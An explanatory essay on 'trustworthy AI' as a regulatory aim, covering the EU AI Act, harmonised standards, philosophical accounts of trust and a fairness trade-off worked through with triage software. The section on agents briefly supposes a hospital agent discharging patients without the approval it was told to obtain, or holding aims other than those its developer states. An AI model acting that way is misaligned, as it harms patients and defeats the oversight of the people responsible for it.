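# Trustworthiness as an Aim of AI Regulation, and the Alternatives

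## What does it mean for a law to aim at trustworthy AI?

"Trustworthy AI" is the common policy term for artificial intelligence that deserves people's trust. Governments, standards bodies and companies have used the phrase widely since 2019, usually as a heading for a list of good properties such as safety, fairness, transparency and human oversight. It has also entered legislation. In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission calls the EU's AI Act of 2024 the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere and says its aim is to foster trustworthy AI in Europe.

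In the European Commission's *Article 1* text, the purpose of the AI Act is to improve the EU's internal market and to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Trustworthiness is therefore one aim among several, and the aim is specifically to promote the *uptake* of trustworthy AI. Companies cannot breach Article 1 itself, only the specific duties in later articles, and it is not obvious how those duties relate to the word "trustworthy".

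### Aim, requirement, standard, evidence, verdict

A hospital emergency department might use software to sort arriving patients. A nurse enters the patient's age, main complaint and a few measurements, and the software puts the patient in a high-priority or low-priority queue. The nurse sees the result and can change it. The software can fail in two ways. It can put someone with a heart attack in the low-priority queue, or it can put someone with a sprained wrist in the high-priority queue, where treating them takes up time that a sicker patient needs.

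EU law already has a category for such software. In its guidance *Essential Services*, the European Commission classes systems that prioritise patients in emergency departments, without clinical assessment or diagnosis, as high-risk AI systems, a category subject to the Act's main technical duties. Most of those duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the duties start to apply to these systems on 2 December 2027.

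People who call the triage system "trustworthy" in a legal context could be talking about any of five things.

| Level | What it is | For the triage system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim, or regulatory objective | What lawmakers say the law is for | More use of trustworthy AI, with patients' health, safety and rights protected |
| Requirement | A binding duty or property whose breach a regulator or court can establish | The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and a person must be able to oversee it |
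| Technical standard | Detailed instructions, from a standards body, for meeting the requirement | How to measure the error rate, which events to log |
| Evidence | What the provider can put on the table | Of 400 past patients who proved critically ill, the software would have put 12 in the low queue |
| Verdict | A judgement that the evidence is or is not enough | The provider's declaration that the system conforms, and perhaps later a regulator's finding that it does not |

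(The figures are invented.) Meeting the aim at one level does not guarantee meeting it at another, which is easy to miss because the word "trustworthy" is used at more than one level. Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting an "AI trustworthiness framework" to support the Act. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, divides that framework into three parts: logging, transparency and human oversight. A hospital manager who read in a brochure that the triage software followed the framework would learn something about its records, documentation and override button, but not how often it leaves critically ill people waiting.

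Standards matter this much because, under EU law, a provider who follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take the product to meet the requirements the standard covers. For the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC first publish the standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews whether it accurately reflects the law and, if so, has it cited in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then harmonised. The first one for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

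EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026) describes the standard as covering governance, documentation and life-cycle control in organisations that provide AI systems, whatever their sector. Because the standard is about how the company runs itself, the triage provider could follow it fully and still ship software that sorts patients badly. A hospital team with no quality management system would be in breach even if it built an excellent sorter.

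The other standards are late, so providers knew their duties before anyone had settled how to show that they had met them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives this delay as one reason why compliance has been more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

The verdict usually takes the legal form of a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. For a triage system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. If the software also counts as a medical device, the provider must instead follow the procedure in medical device law, under the July 2026 amendment. For many devices, that procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has authorised to do such assessments. The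 value of the verdict depends partly on who reaches it. Smuha and Morandini, in *Trustworthy AI through regulation?*, objected to the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act partly because the provider would decide whether the residual risk, the risk left after all safety measures, was acceptable.

### Trusting, relying and checking

A nurse relies on the triage software by expecting it to sort patients correctly and working accordingly. Reliance requires nothing more than this, so people can rely on thermometers too. Trust goes beyond that expectation, and the usual sign of the difference is that trust can be betrayed as well as disappointed. If the software fails one night, the nurse is disappointed. If patients learn that the hospital had known about the fault for months and kept quiet, they may well feel betrayed, though by the hospital rather than the software. Trustworthiness means deserving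 trust, but in standards and laws it generally means a list of properties that a system should have. Philosophers dispute whether software can deserve trust at all.

Engineers distinguish two kinds of checking, verification and validation. Both start from a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Suppose the triage specification includes the rule that every patient with a recorded blood oxygen reading under 90 per cent goes to the high queue. Verification means checking that the software obeys the rule. Validation means checking that the rule captures what patients need. This rule has a gap, because someone with carbon monoxide poisoning can be close to death while an ordinary finger sensor gives a normal reading. The software would pass verification and still send that patient to the low queue.

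### How the phrase entered policy

The term "trustworthy AI" spread mainly through the work of one committee, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission published an AI strategy in April 2018 and set up the 52-member group that June, with ethics guidelines as its first task. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that governments and private bodies were producing so many AI principles that an organisation working across the EU could not tell which to follow. *Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI* also presents the idea as a response to mounting public criticism of AI systems that were spreading into sensitive areas of life without proper checks.

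The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and with regard to its social environment. Under these three criteria, the guidelines, which were entirely voluntary, set out seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability, and a list of questions developers can use to assess themselves.

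"Lawful" became a separate component only after comments on the draft. The draft had two components, the first of which combined fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles. Commenters complained that this confused ethics with law, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. Smuha reports that a small legal task force then separated law from ethics. This made sense for a voluntary code, but it makes the definition awkward to use in a statute, since a requirement that AI be trustworthy in this sense would partly be a requirement that it comply with the law.

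Other bodies soon took up the phrase, each with its own account of what it covered. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles for the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a non-binding resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development, limited to non-military uses. In the EU, the phrase moved from guidance towards law. The expert group used it again in its June 2019 policy recommendations, which urged the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and prior oversight for AI that significantly affects people's lives. In 2021 the Commission proposed binding requirements for high-risk systems, which Smuha and Morandini note were inspired by the group's seven requirements. Lawmakers wrote the aim into Article 1 in 2024 and repeated it in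 the opening recital of the July 2026 amendment.

### The 2019 objections

Critics objected to the group's membership as well as its central idea. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a consultation response published by the watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi (2019) counted 24 business representatives, 17 academics, five people from civil society and six others. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives, or 26 industry members if lobby associations are included, and four experts in ethics. On either count, industry had about half the seats. Klöver and Fanta also report that two members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the developer Urs Bergmann, had drawn up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, and that industry representatives got the term removed from the document.

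In Smuha's more favourable account, the group worked by consensus, so no bloc could impose its views. Every member signed, and the divisions on the most disputed points were often not between industry and the rest. Both accounts can be true, because a consensus rule stops any faction from writing the text alone but also lets each faction get wording removed. The final version kept a statement that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off.

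None of this shows that the concept is a bad one. Loi's questions about the concept itself bear more directly on legislation, and several of them are still hard to answer:

- What does "trustworthy" add to "reliable" or "ethical"?
- Is it the AI that should be trustworthy, or the people behind it, or some combination?
- Who is supposed to do the trusting? An engineer who maintains the triage software and a patient in the waiting room stand in quite different relations to it.
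- If the provider retrains the software on new data, is it still the system that people had come to trust?

Loi also pointed out that it is odd to put transparency at the centre of a framework about trust. Part of trusting someone is being willing to rely on them without checking, and transparency is mainly useful to people who want to check.

The final guidelines dealt with the question about people by widening the object: trustworthiness was to cover all the actors and processes around a system throughout its life, and not only the software. For the triage system that would take in the provider, the hospital's management and the nurses. The answer did not satisfy everyone. Metzinger, a member of the group, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in a commentary that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* excerpts, on the ground that only humans can be trustworthy.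 (Metzinger also thought the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.)

### The premise behind the policy

The AI Act, a law on product safety and fundamental rights, is concerned with trust in large part for economic reasons. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, predicted that an ethical approach would generate user trust and so lead to wider uptake. The Commission's overview of the AI Act likewise links its package of AI measures with more uptake, investment and innovation. The reasoning is that trustworthy systems win trust, people use systems they trust, and that use brings benefits.

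Each step is a factual claim, and any of them could be false in the emergency department while the others are true. Nurses might ignore accurate software because the previous software was poor, or rely on inaccurate software because its screen is well designed. The step from trust to use hardly applies to patients, since the hospital buys the software and uses it to sort them whether or not they trust it. Using the software brings a benefit only if it sorts patients better than the nurses did before, or frees the nurses' time for something more valuable.

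### Four tests for a regulatory aim

An aim does not need to be as exact as a duty. "Public health" tells nobody what to do on a Monday morning, and it is a perfectly good reason to pass a law. But aims do have work to do. Drafters derive requirements from them, standards committees fill in the detail with them in mind, and EU courts interpret unclear provisions in the light of a law's purpose. It is therefore fair to ask of any proposed aim whether it leads to duties that do well on four questions:

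1. Does it tell a provider what to do?
2. Can an outsider check whether the provider has done it?
3. Does it cover the harms that matter?
4. Can a useful system meet it?

It is easy to do well on some of these. Suppose lawmakers aimed only at traceability and required the triage software to log every decision. The provider would know exactly what to build, an inspector could confirm it in an afternoon, and any competent product could comply. But logging alone would not move a dying patient out of the low-priority queue.

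An aim of fairness covers more of what matters but gives much less guidance. Loi observed that an "even" distribution of outcomes can mean several conflicting things. It could mean that men and women have the same chance of entering the high-priority queue, or that critically ill men and critically ill women do. If a larger share of the men than of the women who arrive are critically ill, software that never makes a mistake satisfies the second reading and violates the first. A provider told only to be fair would have to choose between these readings, and an inspector might disagree with the choice.

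Or lawmakers could aim to eliminate the worst harm by requiring that the software never put a critically ill patient in the low queue. This rule is clear, it addresses what patients and their families fear most, and a single case would prove a breach. But a provider can be sure of complying only by sending everyone to the high queue, which leaves the nurse with one queue and no indication of whom to see first.

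## Can something that is not a moral agent be trustworthy?

Software can log its decisions, and it can treat men and women evenly in one sense or another. Some philosophers think that it cannot be trustworthy at all, however well its makers build it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Trust differs from reliance, because trust can end in betrayal and reliance only in disappointment.
2. Nothing can betray anyone unless it is capable of goodwill, of making commitments or of bearing responsibility for what it does.
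3. AI systems are capable of none of these.
4. AI systems therefore cannot betray anyone, so people can rely on them but cannot, strictly speaking, trust them.
5. Nothing can deserve trust if nobody can trust it. AI systems can therefore be reliable but not trustworthy.

On this argument, triage software is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, much as a number is neither heavy nor light, so denying that it is trustworthy does not liken it to a con artist. If the argument is right, a law that promotes trustworthy AI promotes something that cannot exist, even if the law's duties are good.

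### Goodwill, commitment and judgement

The philosopher Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay on trust started much of the modern debate, held that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could use them as a clock. If Kant overslept, the neighbours would be late and perhaps annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he did not take the walks for their benefit.

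Katherine Hawley defines trust in terms of commitment rather than goodwill. On her definition, quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026), trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Suppose a nurse happens to arrive twenty minutes early every day, and colleagues come to count on it. If the nurse then arrives on time one day, they have no grounds for complaint, because the nurse never committed to being early. Motives matter much less on this account than on Baier's, so a nurse who keeps to the rota only for the pay can still be trustworthy about it.

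Onora O'Neill's work is more about how people judge whom to trust. Because deceivers often win trust and honest people often fail to, more trust is not an improvement in itself. She also thinks that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but need not agree about whether to trust them. This raises a difficulty for the policy use of "trustworthy", because competent inspectors ought to agree about error rates and event logs, which makes them evidence of reliability by O'Neill's criterion.

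### Ryan's test

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020), a reply to the EU expert group's guidelines, gives the fullest version of the objection. Ryan breaks trust into five parts and checks AI against three families of theory. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what one needs. On the affective account, it means counting on their goodwill, and on the normative account, it means expecting them to do what they ought to.

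| Part of trusting someone | Rational | Affective | Normative | Does AI qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that they will do it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief that they are competent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerability to what they do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possible betrayal | Not needed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Motive | Any or none | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | Only where none is needed |

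AI therefore meets the conditions of the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes reliance, not trust. He uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. The women can predict his behaviour and plan around it, so on the rational account they trust him, which seems wrong.

Ryan holds that AI fails on the affective account because it feels nothing, so the fact that someone is counting on it cannot move it, even if engineers program it to react as though it cared. On the normative account, it fails because nobody can sensibly blame it. Ryan discusses a story by Herman Tavani about a future self-driving car whose robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light while Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the robot could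 not have done otherwise.

Ryan's argument depends heavily on counting the rational account as a theory of reliance rather than trust. Someone who thinks trust is a kind of prediction can accept that the women trust their employer, and on that view people can trust software too. The normative test also combines two separate conditions, being subject to a standard and being open to blame. A smoke alarm meets only the first, since it ought to go off when there is smoke but nobody blames it if it doesn't.

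Metzinger more bluntly calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because he thinks only humans can be trustworthy. That would rule out hospitals and companies too, and Ryan notes that philosophers disagree about those. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Ryan quotes, is more concerned about responsibility. She argues that people who design an artefact to do something and then hold it responsible for doing it are disowning their responsibility for the design. Her argument does not depend on AI lacking any particular capacity, since an engineer who built a machine with feelings would still be responsible for building it.

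### Replies that do without a mind

One reply is that artefacts can have obligations without having minds, because their functions set norms for them. A washing machine that shreds clothes is malfunctioning, though it is not to blame. On this view, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do what its functions require.

Some functions come from design, which is what the maker intended. Others come from history, which is what earlier things of the same kind did that people found useful enough to keep making them. When the two conflict, history takes priority, so makers cannot lower the standard by designing badly. If a provider designed triage software to ignore chest pain, the software would work as intended and still be untrustworthy, because hospitals use triage software to find patients with symptoms like that.

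This reply has an advantage over a bare list of properties because it gives a reason for including some and leaving others out. Software that scores loan applicants should provide reasons for its refusals so that applicants know how to improve their chances, but a patient may gain very little from an explanation of a complicated diagnostic calculation.

But the function a system gets from its history may not serve the people who depend on it. If hospitals keep buying triage software because it lets them employ fewer nurses, then saving on nurses is part of the software's function, and it could meet that norm while harming patients. New kinds of system have hardly any history, so their function would have to come from the designer's intentions alone. The account also implies that a working thermometer is trustworthy. Its defenders can accept this, but then "trustworthy AI" means little more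 than AI that does its job properly, which could be called "reliable" instead.

Another reply is that policymakers use "trustworthy" as a term for AI that is both reliable and ethically acceptable. Only one of the expert group's seven requirements is about technical robustness and safety, and the others cover much that an overall performance score can miss. For example, software that detects skin cancer might match dermatologists in tests and still do badly on dark skin, if too few of its training images showed dark skin. On this view, trust in AI and trust between people are distinct notions, but both require reliability and something more, and both matter when people are vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome.

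When a friend holds a ladder, the "something more" that trust needs is the friend's obligation not to let go, whereas for software it is fairness, transparency and human oversight. Software's lack of goodwill then doesn't matter, since nobody has claimed that trust in AI needs goodwill.

This probably answers the charge of nonsense, but it is less clear that it justifies the word "trust". Part of what the ethical requirements add is more careful measurement of reliability, because missed cancers on dark skin are errors, and error rates for each group would reveal them. The friend's obligation is also a reason to expect decent conduct in new situations, whereas a fairness score from last year's patients is much weaker evidence that this year's will be treated fairly.

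### Promises, and who makes them

Hawley's account looks easier to extend to machines than Baier's, because it requires commitments but not kind motives. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) treats all human trust in AI as trust that a "contract" will hold. A contract is any behaviour the user is supposed to be able to count on, and the paper argues that any discussion of trust in AI must make the contract explicit.

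They ask the reader to imagine a model that is right only half the time, no better than guessing. An explanation of the model then shows that it is right more often about some groups of people than others. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but a loan officer can now reasonably trust it for the groups it handles well, without believing that it is good in general.

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, calls the whole set of such contracts a system's trustworthiness profile. One contract might be to keep accuracy above 90 per cent, and another to keep the false positive rate at or below 7.5 per cent across demographic groups. Ferrario then defines a score that tracks how well the system is keeping its contracts over time. In a toy example with only the accuracy contract, the score is 1 while accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 while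 it is at least 70 but below 90, and 0 below that. (In the 2026 paper Ferrario uses profiles and scores of this kind to ask when an updated system is still the same system.)

The toy contract would be terrible for emergency triage. Suppose that 5 in every 100 arriving patients are critically ill. Software that puts everyone in the low-priority queue is right about the other 95, so it scores a perfect 1 while failing every critically ill patient. Ferrario's real profiles would contain many more contracts, but someone still has to choose them. If providers choose, they have a reason to promise little, and on Hawley's account they could do so and remain trustworthy, because a trustworthy person avoids taking on commitments that they may not keep. Lawmakers would therefore have to set the minimum that providers must promise.

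Who made the promise is also unclear. The software did not write its contract or agree to it. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues favour the term partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. But if the developer has the obligation, the developer breaks it when accuracy falls to 80 per cent, and a nurse who feels betrayed should feel betrayed by the developer. This seems correct, and it concedes a good deal to Ryan.

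*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) goes further in the same direction. It holds that, to be trustworthy, institutions, programs and other things that are not agents must be designed to respond to the fact that people are counting on them. People then trust the partnership between AI and humans, including the oversight arrangements. In the emergency department, this partnership would include the software, the nurse who can overrule it and whoever at the provider investigates reports of missed heart attacks. A patient can more plausibly trust that arrangement than a classifier, although the nurse might be too busy to overrule the software.

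### The special risk of relying on an agent

In *The Necessity and Possibility of Trustworthy AI*, Braun and Albrecht (2023) argue that the purpose of trust is to manage "agential risk", the risk of cooperating with others who act autonomously. A surgeon who delegates part of an operation cannot specify every movement in advance, and would gain nothing from delegating if they had to. People delegate tasks to AI for similar reasons, especially in unfamiliar conditions, so control strict enough to remove the risk would also remove the benefit.

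They define trust as a relation between two agents and a task. The trusted agent must be the one performing the task, so trusting the developer is not enough. A trustworthy agent must be reliable, competent at the task and properly motivated, where "properly" means having a moral or other normative justification.

This leads to a dilemma: people need trustworthy AI because AI systems create agential risk, but AI systems apparently cannot be trustworthy because they cannot justify what they do. Braun and Albrecht think that AI may have internal states that cause behaviour as beliefs and desires do, but they see no evidence that it has a point of view from which it justifies its own actions. They therefore call such systems "pseudo-agents".

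Their solution is joint agency. Developers can supply the justification that the system cannot, by giving it aims they can defend and explaining those aims openly. The system still performs the task, so trusting it involves more than trusting the developers.

The weaker half of the dilemma is the claim that trust is necessary, because people have many other ways to deal with agential risk. Banks require two signatures on large payments, employers buy insurance against theft by staff, and hospitals restrict which drugs a junior doctor can prescribe. These measures let people delegate with less trust. The proposed way out of the dilemma is also incomplete, because a developer can offer an excellent justification for aims that the system does not have. Training may have produced different ones.

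### Do the agents of 2026 change the argument?

The triage software turns a few measurements into one of two labels, and it is hard to see what it could be committed to. AI agents, which plan and carry out series of actions using other software, are a harder case. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent's error can travel through a sequence of actions and affect things outside the model. Agents now work alone for long stretches, and some developers train them on published statements of how they should behave.

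A hospital might put an agent in charge of beds overnight, with instructions never to discharge anyone without a doctor's approval. The agent would read the waiting list, book scans and move patients between wards. Would it still lack all three capacities that the objection names?

An AI system's ability to work alone is not evidence of goodwill, since a ship's autopilot can steer for days without caring where the ship goes. Training the system on a statement about caring for people is not much better evidence, because such training could produce considerate behaviour whether or not the system feels anything.

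The agent can, however, do much of what commitment involves. It can accept a task, state what it will do, keep to the plan when circumstances change and report that it cannot finish. Hawley's account does not require any particular motive for this. The published statement also supplies a public standard. If the agent discharges a patient without approval, the family can complain that it did what its developer said it would not do, and not only that it malfunctioned. But commitments usually also give the other party a claim to something when they are broken, such as an apology or compensation. The agent has no money to pay compensation, and it would lose nothing by apologizing.

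The question of responsibility has changed least. Ryan argues that companies must take responsibility for the products they release even when those products behave unexpectedly, against the argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for systems that learn and act in ways their makers did not foresee. When a system takes a long series of actions without supervision, it is harder to find out whose decision caused a harm, which is a reason to decide beforehand who will be responsible.

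So the third premise is less secure than it was in 2020, mainly on commitment. Ryan also limited the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, and treated anything more general as speculative. An agent that can write code, manage beds and draft letters to families is hard to classify as narrow.

Engineers have mostly gone ahead without settling any of this. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) treats trustworthiness as an engineering property because it holds that competence at a task is no longer enough evidence for handing over consequential decisions. It finds weaknesses across several fields, including audits that cover only fragments of an agent's work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* likewise concludes that agents' capabilities are improving faster than the methods for constraining, explaining and auditing them. A hospital may therefore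 have quite good evidence that its agent can manage beds but much poorer evidence that it will follow the rule about discharges.

### What harm can the word do in a law?

Lawmakers can define a term as they like without waiting for philosophers to agree, just as company law treats a company as a person without supposing that it has a body. If a statute defined trustworthy triage software as software that met certain requirements, the phrase would make sense in that statute even if Metzinger were right about ordinary language. Lawmakers need only consider whether using the word does any harm.

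Ryan thinks that calling AI trustworthy raises the status of the tool and lets the people who develop and use it escape responsibility. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) similarly warns against assigning responsibility to agents that cannot bear it, though it expects people to keep using the term. Both warnings are predictions about how people will react to a word. They do not follow from the AI Act's legal structure, under which a provider could not defend itself by arguing that the software, rather than the provider, had promised accuracy.

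The harm could still occur in less formal ways. The Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit, observes in a blog post that nobody talks about a "trustworthy plane". Trust matters greatly in aviation, but people place it in pilot training, safety standards and the authorities that oversee aircraft design. Lawmakers and engineers use more practical terms such as safety and compliance. The foundation argues that the phrase "trustworthy AI" attaches trust to the tool and so draws attention away from the system of accountability around it. It classifies five of the expert group's seven requirements as being about oversight and accountability, one as being about technical performance, and transparency as being about both.

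The post's best example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which led to a breakdown of trust between institutions. National aviation authorities had generally accepted American certification of a plane without repeating the work, because they trusted the American regulator's oversight. After the MAX scandal, authorities around the world asked to certify the plane themselves.

The comparison is less damaging to "trustworthy AI" than it first appears. Aviation law uses "airworthy" to describe the plane, not the people around it, yet regulators still oversee airlines and manufacturers. But "airworthy" lacks the moral connotations of "trustworthy", and the post's other warnings are mostly about those. The post suggests that a trustworthiness label, like an organic sticker on fruit, could close off discussion of whether a public body should be using the tool at all. An official might trust a triage system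 because of its label, and patients would then be subject to that trust without having had any say.

In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel places the change in a longer history. Legal scholars writing about privacy wanted companies that hold personal data to owe their users fiduciary duties, such as the loyalty a lawyer owes a client. Online platforms had "Trust & Safety" teams. In both cases the object of trust was an organisation, which could have legal obligations. With "trustworthy AI", policymakers made the AI system itself the object of trust. Audits and safety benchmarks followed, since these mostly examine how a system performs.

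Angel objects that moving trust from companies to AI systems narrows two of its central features, unequal power and vulnerability. Vulnerability comes to mean only exposure to technical error, which excludes, for example, the position of a hospital whose only affordable triage system comes from a company that can double the price. Testing the software would not reveal that problem, and requiring the provider to make the software accurate would not solve it. Critics of the earlier privacy proposals had already objected that talk of trust legitimised corporate power, so Angel does not want simply to move trust back to companies. Angel instead proposes examining the whole system of incentives and power within which companies build and sell AI.

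Giving up the word "trustworthy" for artificial things would also mean giving up "untrustworthy." Patients who suspect a hospital's triage software could then say only that they would rather not rely on it. "Distrust" expresses a stronger complaint, which is useful to people who have no choice about whether the hospital uses the software on them.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier shows how someone can accept most of the objection and keep the phrase. His talk *AI and Trust*, given before the AI Act became law, distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust, such as trusting a friend to deliver a parcel, depends on knowing someone's character and intentions. Social trust, such as paying the post office to deliver it, is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably, and it rests largely on laws and security technology.

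Schneier fears that people will mistake AI services for friends because they talk like people, and that companies will exploit the mistake. The danger is greater for a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms than for software that only a nurse sees. Schneier wants regulation to bind the companies behind AI, and thought lawmakers were wrongly regulating the systems instead. Yet in the same talk, Schneier calls for laws that enforce the trustworthiness of AI, meaning that authorities should be able to detect violations and impose penalties large enough to change how companies behave. In the emergency department, that would include penalising a provider that knew its software was missing heart attacks and did not tell the hospital.

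## Is "trustworthy" precise enough to put in a law?

Schneier wants authorities to detect and punish violations, which requires someone to decide what counts as a violation. Lawmakers can define "trustworthy" in a statute before philosophers agree on what it means, but the definitions they are most likely to borrow differ from each other.

### Four accounts of trustworthiness

Besides the EU expert group's guidelines and the OECD's principles, two other texts have been influential. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, defined trustworthiness in a 2020 technical report on AI.

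| Text | What trustworthiness consists of | Later changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU expert group (2019) | Human oversight and agency; safe and robust technology; privacy and sound management of data; transparency; fairness, including diversity and non-discrimination; the well-being of society and the environment; accountability | Same seven requirements; a fuller self-assessment checklist followed in 2020 |
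| NIST (2023) | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed | Supplement on generative AI in 2024; in July 2025 the White House called for cuts to the framework, including its references to misinformation and diversity |
| OECD (2019) | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability | Revised in May 2024 |
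| ISO/IEC (2020) | The ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way | Same definition in the bodies' 2022 vocabulary for AI |

The three lists agree on safety, security, transparency, accountability, fairness and privacy. They differ most on human oversight and effects on society. The EU group makes human oversight a separate requirement, and the OECD puts it under human rights. NIST leaves it out of its seven characteristics and covers it in its risk management advice. A triage system that sorted patients with no nurse involved would fail the EU group's list for that reason alone. It would fail NIST's list only if the nurse's absence made the system, for example, less safe or less accountable.

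NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics on its list, since protecting patients' data does not make up for sorting patients wrongly. The rest of the framework describes four activities: govern, map, measure and manage. For the hospital, these would mean deciding who is responsible, working out who could be harmed, testing the error rates and acting on the results. But NIST deliberately does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so a hospital could complete all four activities and accept a system that misses 2 per cent of urgent patients, or one that misses 20 per cent.

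The ISO/IEC definition has no fixed list of properties, so the problem becomes deciding whose expectations matter. Patients expect to be seen quickly, nurses expect few false alarms, and the hospital's finance director may expect savings on staff. The most useful word in the definition is "verifiable", because it rules out expectations that nobody could check.

Revisions to a voluntary text are a minor nuisance, but they matter more once a law refers to that text. The OECD's 2024 revision, for example, calls for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. Texas's 2025 AI law gives companies a defence in some cases if they substantially follow the latest version of NIST's generative AI supplement. If NIST changes the supplement, the defence changes too, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

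### What a list leaves open

Even if lawmakers chose one list and never changed it, providers would still have to decide what to do when two items conflict. For example, to find out whether the triage software makes more mistakes about one ethnic group, the hospital has to record patients' ethnicity, which reduces their privacy somewhat. A more complicated model might miss fewer heart attacks but be harder to explain.

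The EU expert group asked developers to document such trade-offs, and not to go ahead if they found none that was ethically acceptable. NIST says that the right balance depends on the context and the values at stake. This is sensible advice for a conscientious developer, but an inspector could enforce very little of it, since a provider could document almost any choice.

Better engineering can soften some of these conflicts. Others are mathematical, including one within the single item of fairness. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set it out in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using four quantities. For the triage software they are:

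- **Prevalence:** the share of patients who are urgent, meaning that they ought to be in the high-priority queue.
- **Precision:** the share of patients in the high queue who are urgent.
- **Miss rate:** the share of urgent patients whom the software puts in the low queue.
- **False positive rate:** the share of non-urgent patients whom it puts in the high queue.

Any three of these fix the fourth. Of *N* patients, prevalence × *N* are urgent, and the software catches a share of them equal to 1 − miss rate. For each urgent patient in the high queue, there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision non-urgent ones. Dividing the number of non-urgent patients in the high queue by the number of non-urgent patients overall gives Chouldechova's formula:

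False positive rate = (prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × (1 − miss rate)

Now suppose that half of the older patients who arrive are urgent, but only a fifth of the younger ones. The software has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both groups. For every 1,000 patients in each group, the results are:

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
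| Urgent, in the high queue | 400 | 160 |
| Urgent, in the low queue | 100 | 40 |
| Not urgent, in the high queue | 100 | 40 |
| Not urgent, in the low queue | 400 | 760 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Miss rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A non-urgent older patient is four times as likely as a non-urgent younger one to end up in the high queue. The provider could try to lower the older group's false positive rate to 5 per cent, but that would change the group's precision, its miss rate or both. If precision stayed at 80 per cent, the miss rate would rise to 80 per cent, leaving 400 of the 500 urgent older patients in the low queue. If the miss rate stayed at 20 per cent, precision would have to rise to about 94 per cent. That would require software that was better at distinguishing urgent older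 patients from non-urgent ones, and a place in the high queue would then indicate a different probability of urgency for each age group.

The provider could more easily equalise the false positive rates by raising the lower one. Putting another 120 non-urgent younger patients in the high queue would make both rates 20 per cent. But this would be worse, because half of the younger patients in that queue would then not need to be there.

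Software can have the same precision, miss rate and false positive rate across groups only if the groups have the same prevalence or the software produces no false positives (leaving aside software that never uses the high queue).

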